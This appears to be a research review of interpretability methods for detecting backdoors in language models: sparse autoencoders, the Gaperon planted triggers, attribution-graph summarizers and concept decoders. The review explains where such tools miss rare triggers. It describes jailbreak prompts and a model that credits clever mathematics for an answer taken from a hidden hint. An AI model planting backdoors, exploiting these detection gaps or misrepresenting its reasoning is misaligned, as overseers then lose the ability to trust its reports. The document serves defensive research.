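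For physics, they expanded 9,200 tokens of research papers into 13.9 million tokens of related web text. The specialized SAE had features for a higher proportion of rare physics terms than one trained further on general text. Searching by meaning worked better than searching by keyword, especially when they tested the SAEs on physics text in a different format.

They also tested a specialized SAE on a classifier trained to tell professors from nurses. The classifier's training data included only male professors and female nurses, so it could rely on gender. Using the SAE to remove gender-related features raised accuracy for the worst-classified group by 12.5%. The search for the SAE's training text started from just five biographies.

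Another of their changes is to the loss. Tilted training replaces the average loss over a batch of N tokens with

tilted loss = (1/t) · ln[(1/N) · Σ exp(t · lossᵢ)]

When t is close to zero, the tilted loss is close to the ordinary average. As t grows, it approaches the largest loss in the batch. Suppose 999 tokens have a loss of 1 and one token has a loss of 5. The unusual token has 0.1% of the weight in the training update with an ordinary average, and about 75% with t = 2. Muhamed and colleagues report that tilted training improved the detection of concepts but made control of the model through features somewhat less precise. Like a maximum, the tilted loss is sensitive to faulty data.

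Vafaii and colleagues' method, BeFOND, corrects the learning speed directly by rescaling each update using an estimate of how often the features are active. They prove that this removes the effect of rarity when the estimate matches the batch. On artificial data with 16,384 features, BeFOND detected the rarest quarter better than every alternative they tested. On activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, its best single features identified concepts with an average accuracy of 78.9%, compared with 77.4% for a standard alternative. BeFOND also needs more computation.

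Specialized training has a different limit, because the search needs examples to start from. A team worried about sabotaged computer code can collect code, but it can't choose examples if it has no idea what the backdoor does.

### Where rarity does not hurt

Absorption, a common defect of SAEs, damages the more general feature rather than the rarer one. The general feature fails to activate on some relevant inputs because a more specific feature already includes its information. For example, a feature for words starting with S may fail to activate on "short" because the SAE also has a feature for that word. *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the sparsity constraint encourages this. If a token needs strengths of 3 and 4 along two directions at right angles, two separate features add 7 to the penalty, but one feature pointing in the combined direction adds only 5.

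Absorption leaves gaps in the more common, general feature, while the specific feature still activates when it should. If an SAE did learn a feature for a trigger, that feature could absorb part of a more general one, such as a feature for insecure code. Someone monitoring only the general feature would then miss the cases where the trigger was present.

Jin and colleagues add a term to the loss that discourages an SAE from dividing one concept among features with similar directions and pushes similar features apart. The push is weaker for rarely active features, so that they have time to settle on a useful direction. The term reduced absorption without making reconstructions worse, but it doesn't ensure that an SAE learns a feature for a backdoor.

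### Where a known backdoor's signal travels

The best evidence on SAEs and backdoors comes from Gaperon, a family of English-French language models whose developers planted harmless backdoors during the original training. One three-word phrase in mock Latin makes the model continue an English text in French, and another makes it continue in German. A research group at Inria in Paris traced how the triggers work, then trained SAEs on the models.

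Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, used activation patching on versions with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Information about the trigger formed between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers. They listed the ten attention heads that mattered most for each trigger and the ten that mattered most when the model continued ordinary text in the same language. Between three and six heads were on both lists, whereas chance would give well under one on average. The backdoor therefore reuses many of the attention heads that process ordinary French and German, so a search for strange-looking components could miss it.

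*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model's 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 combine the trigger's nine tokens into a signal at the last token's position. The signal then passes through the middle layers, and the final MLP layer turns it into higher scores for French words. Patching that MLP restored about 62% of the trigger's effect.

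The trigger changed the average logit difference between French and English words by roughly 6 nats, and no single head in the early layers restored more than about 3% of that change, or about 0.2 nats. In the running example, the largest noise value for an idle component was 0.39 nats. A table of single-head effects could therefore contain the start of this circuit without any entry standing out, even in the tails. The final MLP does stand out, but it also matters for ordinary French.

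Kulumba and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish French activations from English ones. In the middle layers, from about layer 17 to layer 26, the classifiers labeled the triggered text as English, even though corrupting the signal at any layer stopped the switch to French. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the signal is at right angles to the direction for ordinary French. The geometric evidence for this is weak, because that direction was poorly defined in those layers. But the classifiers' failure shows that looking for signs of the final behavior in the middle layers can miss the backdoor.

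The study also supports an earlier worry about methods that search for a trigger step by step. The median logit difference was −0.5 with the nine trigger tokens in a random order, −0.7 with no trigger, and +5.5 with the real trigger. A prompt with all the right tokens in the wrong order therefore gave almost no sign of being close to the trigger.

Corrupting the whole activation at the last token could also make the model produce nonsense, because that position carries everything else the model needs to predict the next word. An SAE might separate the trigger's signal from the rest.

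### Finding the trigger with features

Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, tested this by training SAEs on the two smaller Gaperon models, using 4 billion tokens of text for most of the SAEs. Triggers appeared in about 0.02% of the examples in one version of the data, about 1% in an enriched version, and none in a third.

They took activations from three places in a layer: the output of its attention heads, the output of its MLP, and the residual stream, which is the running total that every layer reads from and adds to. They also compared two types of SAE. JumpReLU sets a feature's activation to zero unless it passes a threshold. Matryoshka BatchTopK keeps only the strongest activations across a batch and trains smaller dictionaries inside a larger one.

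To find features specific to the trigger, they compared 5,000 triggered prompts with ordinary requests for translation and with samples of the model's training text. The translation requests help to rule out features that merely respond to a change of language. They scored each feature with F1, which combines precision (the share of the feature's activations that are on triggered prompts) and recall (the share of triggered prompts that activate it):

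F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

An F1 score of 1 requires perfect precision and recall, and a low value for either pulls the score down. For example, a feature in the last layer had 95% recall but 19% precision, which gives an F1 of 0.32.

The table shows the F1 of the best French detector in the larger model. Each score summarizes 12 SAEs with different settings. The median columns show the median F1 across these SAEs, using the best feature from each.

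| Layer and type of SAE | Best, 0.02% triggered | Best, 1% triggered | Median, 0.02% triggered | Median, 1% triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15, JumpReLU | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| 15, Matryoshka | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| 26, JumpReLU | 0.30 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 26, Matryoshka | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

At layer 15, enrichment made detection nearly certain, where before it had depended on luck. At layer 26, it greatly improved the best result but did not change the median. A team that trained a single SAE there would probably still have a poor detector, and even with all 12 SAEs, it couldn't identify the good one without a known trigger. The German results follow the same pattern.

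F1 also depends on how common the trigger is in the test. Suppose a feature activates on every triggered prompt and on 0.1% of the others. With 5,000 triggered prompts and 100,000 others, its F1 is 0.99. With only ten triggered prompts in a million, the same feature has about 1,000 false alarms and an F1 of 0.02.

### Detecting is not controlling

Antoun and colleagues call a feature a detector if it has a high F1, and a causal handle if changing it changes the behavior. They tested for causal handles with ablation and steering, using 100 prompts for each. In ablation, they replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, zeroed up to ten of the best detectors, and measured how much less often the model switched to French on prompts with a trigger. In steering, they added one feature's direction to the activations on prompts without a trigger and measured how often the model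 switched to French.

If the reconstruction alone stops the switch to French, removing features afterwards can't show whether those features caused the switch. An ablation therefore counted only if at least half of the triggered prompts still led to French with reconstruction alone.

At layer 15 with enriched data, some features in each of the three places had an F1 of 1.0, but only residual-stream features controlled the behavior. Their best steering rate was 89%, and their largest ablation drop was 79 percentage points. The table shows individual JumpReLU SAEs for the French trigger.

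| Place | Features in dictionary | Target for active features per token | Best F1 | French when steered | French after reconstruction | French after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 131,072 | 5 | 1.00 | 1% | 97% | 100% |
| MLP | 131,072 | 1 | 1.00 | 2% | 98% | 98% |
| Residual stream | 32,768 | 1 | 1.00 | 89% | 82% | 3% |
| Residual stream | 131,072 | 1 | 1.00 | 4% | 89% | 28% |
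| Residual stream | 32,768 | 5 | 1.00 | 1% | 0% | not counted |
| Residual stream | 131,072 | 5 | 1.00 | 1% | 0% | not counted |

The circuit studies help explain the difference. By layer 15, earlier heads have already written the trigger's signal into the residual stream. The layer's own attention heads and MLP can respond to the signal without being needed to pass it on, so removing their response leaves the signal in place. The high French rates after reconstruction are therefore weak evidence about the quality of the attention and MLP SAEs.

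Even in the residual stream, a perfect detector did not guarantee control. Of the four SAEs there, only one could reliably make the model answer ordinary prompts in French, and two erased the triggered behavior when their reconstructions replaced the original activations. These SAEs are unusually sparse, so the results may not carry over to more typical ones, such as those of Jin and colleagues, which had 60 to 120 active features per token.

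A layer whose features detect a behavior poorly can also be a good place to control it. In the smaller model, the best German detector at layer 12 had an F1 of only 0.25, yet ablation there cut the rate of German by as much as 86 points. Discarding the layer because of its low F1 would have lost the best place to suppress German.

Gradient estimates can also overstate a feature's influence. In the last layer of the larger model, a gradient-based estimate ranked two features among the 20 most influential on 92% of prompts. Steering with them produced French at most 3% of the time, and ablating them along with a third feature changed the rate of French from 71% to 77%. Antoun and colleagues conclude that these features reflect a language choice the model has already made.

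Suppressing a behavior was generally easier than causing it. At layer 15, ablation reduced German from 92% of triggered prompts to zero, but steering with features from the same SAEs never produced German. Antoun and colleagues attribute this to the small share of German in the models' training data, which was under 1%. Their own results cast some doubt on this, because a feature from an SAE trained without triggers steered the same model into German 93% of the time. In some of the enriched SAEs, the same feature was the best detector of both the French and German triggers. Such a feature might signal that a trigger is present without specifying the language.

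### SAEs that never saw a trigger

The SAEs trained without triggers come closest to a real search, in which nobody knows the trigger phrase. At layer 15, they still contained features that detected the French trigger with an F1 of 0.82 and the German one with an F1 of 0.91. The SAEs learned these features from other text, and the features happened to respond to the triggers.

Some residual-stream features from these SAEs also steered ordinary prompts into French 91% of the time. But when Antoun and colleagues replaced the activations with those SAEs' reconstructions, triggered prompts led to French only 16% of the time and never to German. The SAEs had learned how the model switches languages but lost the connection between the trigger and the switch. At layer 26, detection was poor, with a best French F1 of 0.17, but some SAEs' reconstructions preserved the behavior. Ablation there reduced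 French from 75% to 39% and German from 92% to 39%.

Even this test was only partly blind. The SAEs' training data contained no triggers, but the researchers used triggered prompts to calculate F1 and choose which features to test. Someone who didn't know the trigger phrase would have had tens of thousands of features and no F1 scores to rank them by. The results are therefore an upper limit on what a blind search with these SAEs could have found.

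All of this evidence comes from one family of models and one kind of harmless behavior, triggered by fixed phrases that the models learned during their original training. A backdoor that responds to a situation instead of a phrase, or that releases behavior that safety training normally suppresses, may work through a different mechanism. SAEs for the largest Gaperon model also didn't train reliably.

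### Choosing features for a backdoor search

Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are better at discovering unknown concepts than at acting on known ones. In large evaluations, simple classifiers trained on a model's activations detected concepts the researchers had specified at least as well as SAEs did. A simple classifier is therefore the better starting point when a team already knows the trigger. An SAE is more useful for producing candidates when nobody knows what to look for, and in that case its training data matters a great deal.

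A team that doesn't know the trigger can still enrich the SAE's training data with it by including more of the text that an attacker could have altered. Suppose 100 of the 100,000 examples in a fine-tuning set, or 0.1%, are poisoned. If the SAE were trained only on general web text, the trigger would probably never appear in its training data. If half of the training data came from the fine-tuning set, about 0.05% of the examples would contain the trigger, compared with 0.02% in the ordinary Gaperon data.

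The team can also compare the model with its predecessor. On the same text, much of the ordinary activity should be similar in both, so a new mechanism makes up a larger share of the difference between them. The team could train an SAE on the difference between the two models' activations, or train a crosscoder, which learns one dictionary for both models. Lasnier and colleagues caution that comparing a clean model with a poisoned one mixes the trigger's circuit with other changes caused by the poisoning. The comparison also requires a version from before the attack, which may not exist if the attacker planted the backdoor during the original training, as Gaperon's developers did.

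Candidates then need to be tested by intervention, both in the residual stream and in individual components. Steering suits a blind search because it needs only ordinary prompts. Antoun and colleagues steered with up to ten features per SAE at four strengths on 100 prompts, which gives at most 4,000 short continuations per SAE. Testing all 32,768 features of a small dictionary at one strength on the same prompts would give about 3.3 million continuations, which would also need summarizing. Steering would also have missed the German backdoor in the enriched SAEs, so when steering a feature doesn't cause a behavior, that is weak evidence that the feature plays no part in it.

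Finally, the team should check that the model still behaves the same way when the SAE's reconstruction replaces its activations. If the trigger is known, the team can measure the triggered behavior directly, as Antoun and colleagues did. If the trigger is unknown, the team can run many prompts with and without the reconstruction and inspect the ones whose outputs change most, since an average over all the prompts would hide them.

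## Having language models write the summary

A dictionary of features still contains thousands of items to interpret, and several recent systems use language models to interpret them. A written description is much easier to read than a table of effects, but it is harder to check because a sentence about what a group of features usually does leaves out the exceptions.

### Attribution graphs

Most of these systems start from an attribution graph, a map of which features influenced which others while a model processed one prompt. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) introduced the method. It replaces the model's MLP layers with a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that learns to reproduce the layers' output from a few active features. Software such as *circuit-tracer* then calculates the direct effect of each input token and active feature on the other features and on the output logits. The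 graph also has error nodes for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce.

The standard example is the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which a model completes with "Austin". The graph for this prompt contains features for Texas, which neither the prompt nor the answer mentions, so it shows an intermediate step.

Finding that step by hand is slow. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) reports that a typical graph for a short prompt has 600 to 5,000 features, even in the small model Gemma-2-2B. A researcher must work out what each feature does and group similar ones into supernodes, such as "Texas" or "capital". This takes an experienced person about two hours per prompt, so 1,000 prompts would take about a working year.

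Each graph covers one prompt, so ordinary prompts can't dilute a backdoor that is active on that prompt. Dilution begins when a system merges features or combines prompts.

### ADAG

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates the whole process for a set of related prompts. Its graphs use individual MLP neurons instead of transcoder features, and include only neurons whose contribution exceeds 0.5% of the combined logits of the model's five most likely next tokens.

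For each neuron on each prompt, they compute an attribution profile made of two lists. One gives each input token's contribution to the neuron's activation, and the other gives the neuron's contribution to each likely output token:

input attribution of token i = xᵢ · ∂a/∂xᵢ

output contribution to token j = a · ∂zⱼ/∂a

Here a is the neuron's activation, xᵢ is the vector that represents input token i, and zⱼ is the logit of output token j.

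To compare two neurons on a prompt, the system measures the similarity u between their input lists and the similarity v between their output lists. It sets negative values to zero and takes the harmonic mean, 2uv/(u + v), as the combined similarity. Two neurons that respond to the same words but push the output in opposite directions therefore get a combined similarity of zero. The system averages the combined similarity over all the prompts in which both neurons appear, then sorts the neurons into groups. The researchers choose how many groups to use, such as 64 for questions about state capitals.

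An explainer model then writes several candidate descriptions of each group's average profile, and a simulator model tries to predict the profile from each description. The system keeps the description whose predictions correlate best with the true values across all prompts, and another model condenses it into a label of a few words. On handmade groups for the Dallas prompt, the explainer's descriptions of inputs scored about as well as an expert's (0.77 against 0.78), and its descriptions of outputs scored better (0.81 against 0.65).

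Arora and colleagues also studied a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safety training. In the prompt, a user in a hurry has five pills left over and can't remember which to take next. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct sometimes recommends taking all five. ADAG sorted the neurons from 150 variants of this prompt into 20 groups. On the basic version, the model gave harmful advice 28% of the time. Switching off a group of 13 neurons labeled "pills safety redirect" raised this to 88%, and doubling the activations of a group of 23 that responded to the word "ridiculous" raised it to 90%.

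Clustering can evidently preserve small groups with large effects. But the behavior was not rare in this dataset, since some variants produced harmful advice more than 80% of the time.

### Probe prompting

Birardi and Paulo use a language model only to write probe prompts, and they group features by fixed rules. For the Dallas prompt, the model writes a few probes with similar wording, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". The system records where each feature is most active in each probe. A feature that always peaks on "Texas" goes into a group called "Texas". One that peaks on small words such as "is" and "the" just before "capital" goes into "Say (capital)".

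In the Dallas graph, the rules put 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups, and 53% of the influence from input to output flowed through them. A human annotation with 21 features in five groups covered 30%.

The groups were tested with 44,596 interventions called entity swaps. For a question about Fort Wayne, for example, a swap suppresses the groups for Indiana and amplifies those for Minnesota, which should change the answer from Indianapolis to Saint Paul. The groups were compared with random features, matched for number and layer, and with the most influential features, matched for total influence.

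| Subject | Pairs | Successful swaps, labeled groups | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Books | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Products | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Paintings | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The labeled groups had an advantage, because each pair counted as a success if any of seven combinations of groups worked, while the random features got three draws. That can't explain the gap for capitals or books, though it might matter for paintings. Swaps into Nevada, Maine, New Hampshire, Vermont and Alaska rarely worked. The averages hide this pattern, and readers can see it only because Birardi and Paulo show the result for every pair of states.

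*Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, an online account of the method, does not claim that the method would immediately extend to larger models or to adversarial settings, which include searches for backdoors.

### Grouping by description, and screening 1,000 graphs

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) take a simpler approach in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*. GPT-5 mini describes each feature from five texts that activate it and from the output tokens it promotes or suppresses. It then groups the 50 most influential features by their descriptions, assigns the rest to those groups in batches, and makes a final pass to merge, rename or drop groups. Annotating a graph with 40–80 features costs about 5 cents, and annotating one with about 585 costs about 60 cents.

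Each group was tested by giving a model the group's description and ten feature descriptions, and asking it to pick the one feature that belonged to the group. The model picked correctly 93% of the time for groups made automatically and 67% for groups made by people. In a second test, on 100 questions like the Dallas one, the system produced a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of them. Suppressing that group made the correct answer less likely, so the group contributed to the answer.

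Patel and colleagues then annotated graphs for 1,000 unfinished passages from Wikipedia. GPT-5.4 rated each graph on five criteria: a hidden intermediate step, competing computations, abstraction, an unexpected mechanism, and any other interesting structure. The researchers reviewed ten graphs and found two of them interesting. In one, the model completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and features for rivers were active although the text hadn't mentioned water.

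This finds good examples with little effort, but it gives no estimate of recall, because nobody reviewed the other 990 graphs. If the team reviewed a random sample of 100 rejected graphs and found nothing of interest, it could be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of the rejected graphs were interesting.

### Predictive Concept Decoders

In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) train a system to answer questions about a model's activations without using a graph. In *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, Steinhardt gives it as an example of a trained assistant.

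An encoder reads the activations from one middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and keeps only the 16 strongest of 32,768 learned concepts at each token. A decoder, an adapted copy of the same model, receives these concepts and a question, but not the activations. The encoder never receives the question, so its concepts have to be useful for many questions.

Training uses web text in passages of 48 tokens. The model reads the first 32, the encoder compresses the activations from the second 16, and the decoder has to predict the last 16 from the concepts. The loss is the usual one for next-token prediction:

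loss = −Σ log P(next token | earlier tokens in the last part, concepts)

Huang and colleagues then freeze the encoder and train the decoder to answer questions about what the model assumes about its user.

The system was tested on three kinds of unusual behavior. In one jailbreak, the model has to complete a story about a dream in which a teacher explains how to do something dangerous. When asked what the assistant was thinking about, the decoder mentioned the dangerous act 50% of the time. No other method, including asking the model itself, reached 30%.

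In the second test, they asked for a large prime number, such as the 9,973rd, and put the answer in the prompt as a secret hint. The model's explanations tended to attribute the answer to clever mathematics, while the decoder's output mentioned the hint far more often. In the third, they added directions for 58 concepts, such as oceans, to the model's activations. The decoder's output named the concept much more often than the model's did, although the decoder hadn't been trained on altered activations.

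Performance on all three generally improved as training grew from 9 million to 72 million tokens. With only 16 concepts per token, the decoder didn't reveal the secret hints at a meaningful rate until training reached 72 million tokens. But the interpretability of the concepts leveled off at about that point, and ordinary SAEs with 50 active features overtook them. So more data alone may not recover what the summary omits.

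### Losses that researchers measured

Patel and colleagues traced the cause of all three missing intermediate steps. In two cases the graph contained the features but the system hadn't grouped them, and in the third the pruned graph didn't contain them. This is the right kind of diagnosis, although it concerns a step that researchers expected on every prompt.

A test on arithmetic exposed a larger loss. Earlier work had found that language models add numbers by two parallel routes, one for the exact digits and one for the rough size of the answer. On about 200 addition prompts, only 12 of the 1,885 groups had names that described an arithmetic mechanism, and most had names such as "plus sign". The groups still scored 87% on the feature-matching test, where chance is 10%. A high score can therefore show that a group is coherent without showing that its description explains anything.

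ADAG did better on addition in a different model, where it found groups that were active when the sum was near 40 or 140, or when it was even. ADAG compares how neurons behave across thousands of sums, whereas Patel and colleagues describe each feature from a few texts. That may explain the better result, but the two studies also used different models and units.

The 16-concept limit in Predictive Concept Decoders excluded useful information that was in the activations. On a jailbreak that hides a request in a word game, removing the limit more than tripled the rate at which the decoder mentioned the dangerous act, even though the decoder had never trained without the limit. Training with the limit still seems to help, because with the limit removed, the decoder outperformed an otherwise identical one trained on the same data without a limit. A team could train with the limit and then search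 both with and without it, though it could trace answers to particular concepts only when using the limit.

The written answers also left out information that was in the list. Llama often errs when comparing decimals such as 9.11 and 9.9, and earlier work traced these errors partly to neurons related to dates. Concepts about dates were among the most active in over 90% of cases, but the decoder mentioned dates or times in only about 30% of its answers.

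ADAG's published labels show a similar loss, which Arora and colleagues did not measure. One table labels a group "Georgia Savannah", and another labels the same group "Georgia Louisiana". According to its full description, the group strongly promotes answers about Georgia and moderately promotes answers about Louisiana, so the first label omits the weaker role.

None of these experiments used a rare mechanism, so they can't tell anyone how often a summary would omit a backdoor.

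### Losses that follow from the designs

The remaining losses are inferred from how the systems work, and some would happen before any language model was involved. ADAG's 0.5% cutoff could remove a mechanism spread over many weak neurons. If a transcoder never learned a feature for a trigger, the trigger's influence would end up in the error nodes, which have no description. ADAG and probe prompting also hold attention patterns fixed when they build graphs, so their graphs don't show why a head attended to a particular token. In the Gaperon models, attention heads handled the early steps of recognizing the trigger.

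Merging is a risk mainly when a backdoor reuses ordinary neurons. Suppose two neurons have a similarity of 0.9 on 99 prompts and zero on the one prompt with a trigger. Their average similarity is 0.89, so ADAG would still group them. Neurons that appear only on triggered prompts are less at risk of being merged, because the average covers only prompts in which both neurons appear. But a handful of backdoor neurons would still need a group of their own, much smaller than the others, and Arora and colleagues chose their clustering method partly because it produces groups of similar size.

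Omitting a rare trigger from a description would barely lower the description's score. Suppose a group's true score is 5 on 100 of 1,000 tokens, 10 on a single trigger token and zero on the rest. A description that predicts everything except the trigger token has a correlation of 0.98 with the true scores, well above ADAG's typical result. If the trigger were the group's only role, omitting it would greatly lower the correlation, so the danger is with groups that also do something ordinary.

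Fixed rules and written instructions can also exclude rare features. Probe prompting leaves out features whose role or name is consistent on fewer than 60% of the probes, and a feature that responds to a phrase found only in the original prompt would probably fail that test. Patel and colleagues tell GPT-5 mini to leave "weak, isolated, or noisy features" ungrouped, along with most word fragments and formatting patterns, and a trigger could easily be one of these. On the 15 graphs that people had also annotated, the final pass removed an average of about 43 features from groups, while the feature-matching score rose by only about one point.

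Their screening of Wikipedia passages would be even less likely to find a backdoor. They kept only prompts on which the model's top guess was the true next word and had a probability of at most 0.8. A backdoor that changed the output would usually make that guess wrong, so the filter would discard the prompt before the judge rated it. A safety search would do better to start with prompts on which the model is confidently wrong. The judge also works from group names and a sample of feature descriptions, so it can't recover a feature that earlier steps left out.

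In a Predictive Concept Decoder, the average loss gives a rare concept little weight, as it does in an SAE. The method for reviving unused concepts could also erase rare ones. Without this method, nearly a third of the concepts stopped appearing during the 72-million-token run, so Huang and colleagues push inactive concepts toward current activations. A concept counts as inactive if it hasn't been among the 16 strongest at any of the last million tokens. If a trigger appeared at one token in a million, its concept would count as inactive about 37% of the time, even if it detected the trigger every time. The push is weak, and nobody has tested whether it would erase such a concept.

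### The case for a learned assistant

A fixed statistic can find only the patterns it measures. For example, a ranking of single-head effects would probably miss the early part of the Gaperon backdoor, which is spread over several heads. A trained assistant reads many activations at once and could learn to combine weak signals. It can also answer a question about each prompt separately, without averaging over them.

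The results on the dream jailbreak and the implanted concepts are the best evidence for this view, because the decoder recognized situations that weren't in its training. But the researchers had introduced the behavior themselves and knew roughly what to ask. They also tried three phrasings of the question for each method and jailbreak, and reported the result from the best one.

False alarms would also be a problem in a real search, as they are for SAE detectors. Even a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 100 false alarms in the running example, which has only five triggered prompts.

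Stronger support would come from training an assistant without the trigger, then comparing it with a method that ranks the largest effects on the same mostly ordinary prompts. If the assistant found more triggered prompts within the same review budget, particularly when no single effect was large, it would have detected something that the ranking did not.

### What a written summary should contain

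Until such a result exists, a team should treat a written summary as an index to the data. It should include at least the following:

- A list of exceptions. A fixed rule should choose them, because a model that writes for clarity tends to leave them out. The list should cover features that the system left ungrouped and prompts that the description predicts badly.
- The counts behind each claim. "This component has almost no effect" should become "Removing this component changed the logit difference by less than 0.5 nats on 9,995 of 10,000 prompts, and lowered it by about 6 nats on the other five."
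- Links to the raw effects. Each claim should point to the stored records behind it. If a model merged several features into a group, the link should lead to each feature's own effects as well as the group's average.
- A score on held-out interventions, with a separate score for the tail. A person or model reads the summary and predicts effects that the writer never had access to. The team should hold out whole prompts, since different interventions on one prompt share whatever is unusual about it.

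The separate score for the largest effects matters because the overall score barely changes when a summary misses a rare mechanism. In the running example, suppose one summary describes the backdoor's component as inactive and another describes the backdoor correctly. Over 10,000 held-out prompts with the same trigger rate, the average error would be 0.083 nats for the first summary and 0.080 for the second. On the ten largest effects, it would be about 3.2 nats for the first and 0.2 for the second.

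## Keeping a separate record of exceptions

A list of exceptions can accompany any kind of summary, whether it consists of words, averages or clusters. The list contains the individual effects that the summary predicts worst.

### Building the list

1. Predict every effect using only the summary. If the summary is a table of averages, the prediction is the component's mean. If it is a set of clusters, the prediction is the cluster's average.
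2. Subtract each prediction from the measured effect, and rank the errors by size.
3. Keep the largest errors, each with its component, prompt and replacement activation.
4. Group the errors that share a component or a kind of input.
5. Rerun each intervention, first unchanged and then with a different replacement activation, and drop the errors that disappear.

Asking a language model to predict 10 million effects from written descriptions would take a lot of compute. The model could instead turn each description into a rule once, such as "about 2 nats on French text, otherwise zero", which ordinary code could then apply.

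The exception list overlaps with the lists of each component's largest effects, but it can include cases they miss. Suppose a component helps a model refuse harmful requests, and removing it lowers the measure by 3 nats on nearly all of them. If a trigger makes the model bypass that component, removing the component has no effect on triggered prompts. These zero effects would never appear among the component's largest, but they would appear in the exception list with an error of 3 nats, provided the summary describes harmful requests separately from other prompts.

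Rerunning 10,000 listed effects three times each adds 30,000 interventions, or 0.3% of the original 10 million, so software can do this before anyone reads the list. If an effect disappears when the replacement changes, the replacement probably caused it. An effect that persists still needs an explanation, because a garbled prompt gives the same strange result every time.

### Fitting the list into a review budget

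If noise were the only other source of error in the running example, the backdoor's five effects of 6 nats would take the top five places on the list, because the largest noise value among 10 million is a little over 0.5 nats. In a real table, ordinary mechanisms and garbled prompts also produce large errors. If 0.1% of the entries have errors as large as the backdoor's, the list will contain about 10,000 false alarms and five true cases. Reviewing them at one minute each would take about 21 eight-hour days.

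A team that can review only 100 entries can check the five true cases and at most 95 false alarms. This requires a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000, which is 100 times lower than 0.1%.

Grouping can close much of this gap when the false alarms have a few common causes. Suppose 25 busy components produce 200 false alarms each, and ten garbled prompts produce 500 each by disturbing 500 components. Grouping by cause sorts these 10,000 false alarms into 35 groups. The backdoor's five errors form one more group, and a reviewer can look at all 36.

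If the false alarms are spread evenly, each component has about ten, and the backdoor's component has about 15. That count is unremarkable, because roughly 80 other components would have at least 15 by chance. The prompts themselves are more informative, because the chance that 15 drawn at random from 10,000 would include all five that contain a particular phrase is about 4 in a quadrillion. Software could check a million phrases for each of the 1,000 components and still be very unlikely to find such a match by chance.

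This search needs several prompts that share a trigger. If the sample contains only one triggered prompt, the team has to build a group by writing variants of it and checking which ones keep the effect. If the trigger is a situation rather than a phrase, the team also has to group prompts by meaning.

If a backdoor is spread over many components, like the early part of the one in Gaperon, none of its individual effects might make the list. Suppose the backdoor in the running example worked through 40 components with effects of 0.2 nats each. Each error would be only two standard deviations, which is common among 10 million effects. The team can also divide each error by the standard deviation of the noise, square it, and add up the results for each prompt. An ordinary prompt would total about 1,000, with a standard deviation of 45, and a triggered one about 1,160. Only about three of the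 ordinary prompts would score that high, so it is worth ranking whole prompts as well as single effects.

### Exceptions that the intervention creates

Some errors that recur on a rerun will be artifacts. An intervention can put a model into a state that no real text would produce, and later layers may then respond in ways they otherwise never do. Grant, Han and colleagues found that interventions commonly push activations away from their natural distribution (*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, 2025). They reduced these departures in a Llama-based model without losing accuracy, but caution that smaller departures don't rule out hidden pathways.

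An obvious way to spot artifacts is to measure how far the altered activation lies from natural ones. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested this method on Qwen2.5-7B, two sizes of Pythia (1.4B and 6.9B) and GPT-2 small, after building hidden pathways into each model. The pathways stayed inactive on every benchmark prompt, so the models' answers didn't change, but an intervention that pushed a model into an unusual state could activate them. Liu and Chen could also switch the pathways off, so they knew exactly which interventions depended on them.

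The study covers 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations. In one task, the model chooses a verb that agrees with its subject, such as "are" after "The keys near the cabinet". In the other, it chooses "he" or "she" after text such as "The king from Paris said that". The main comparison includes only interventions that produced the expected answer. A case is positive if turning off the planted pathways flips the answer, which means the intervention produced the expected answer through the wrong mechanism.

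Liu and Chen also propose a test that looks downstream of the intervention:

1. Record the normal range of each neuron in the later MLP layers, using natural prompts that lead to the same answer.
2. Repeat the intervention while clamping those neurons, which means forcing each one to stay within its range.
3. Measure how much of the answer's lead disappears.

The score is

score = max(0, lead − lead with clamping) / typical natural lead

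where the lead is the logit difference in favor of the answer the model gave. For example, if an intervention gives "she" a lead of 4 nats, clamping reduces it to 1, and the typical natural lead is 3, the score is 1.

The table shows the range of AUROCs across models and tasks. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In three of the four kinds of planted pathway, individual neurons take values outside their normal range. In the fourth, every neuron stays within its range and only the combination of values is unusual.

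| Score | Neurons leave their range | Neurons stay in range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to natural activations (nearest neighbor or local PCA) | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Distance from the natural mean, scaled by ordinary variation (Mahalanobis) | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| How unusual the later layers look | 0.57–0.94 | 0.35–0.91 |
| Clamping test | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Clamping test after projection onto nearby natural activations | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

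On the gender task, the nearest-neighbor and local-PCA distances scored below chance for every model, at 0.21 to 0.46, because the wrong-mechanism successes were closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, typical-looking change alter the decision, while genuine successes often need a larger one. Ranking by distance would therefore put many of the wrong-mechanism successes at the bottom of the list.

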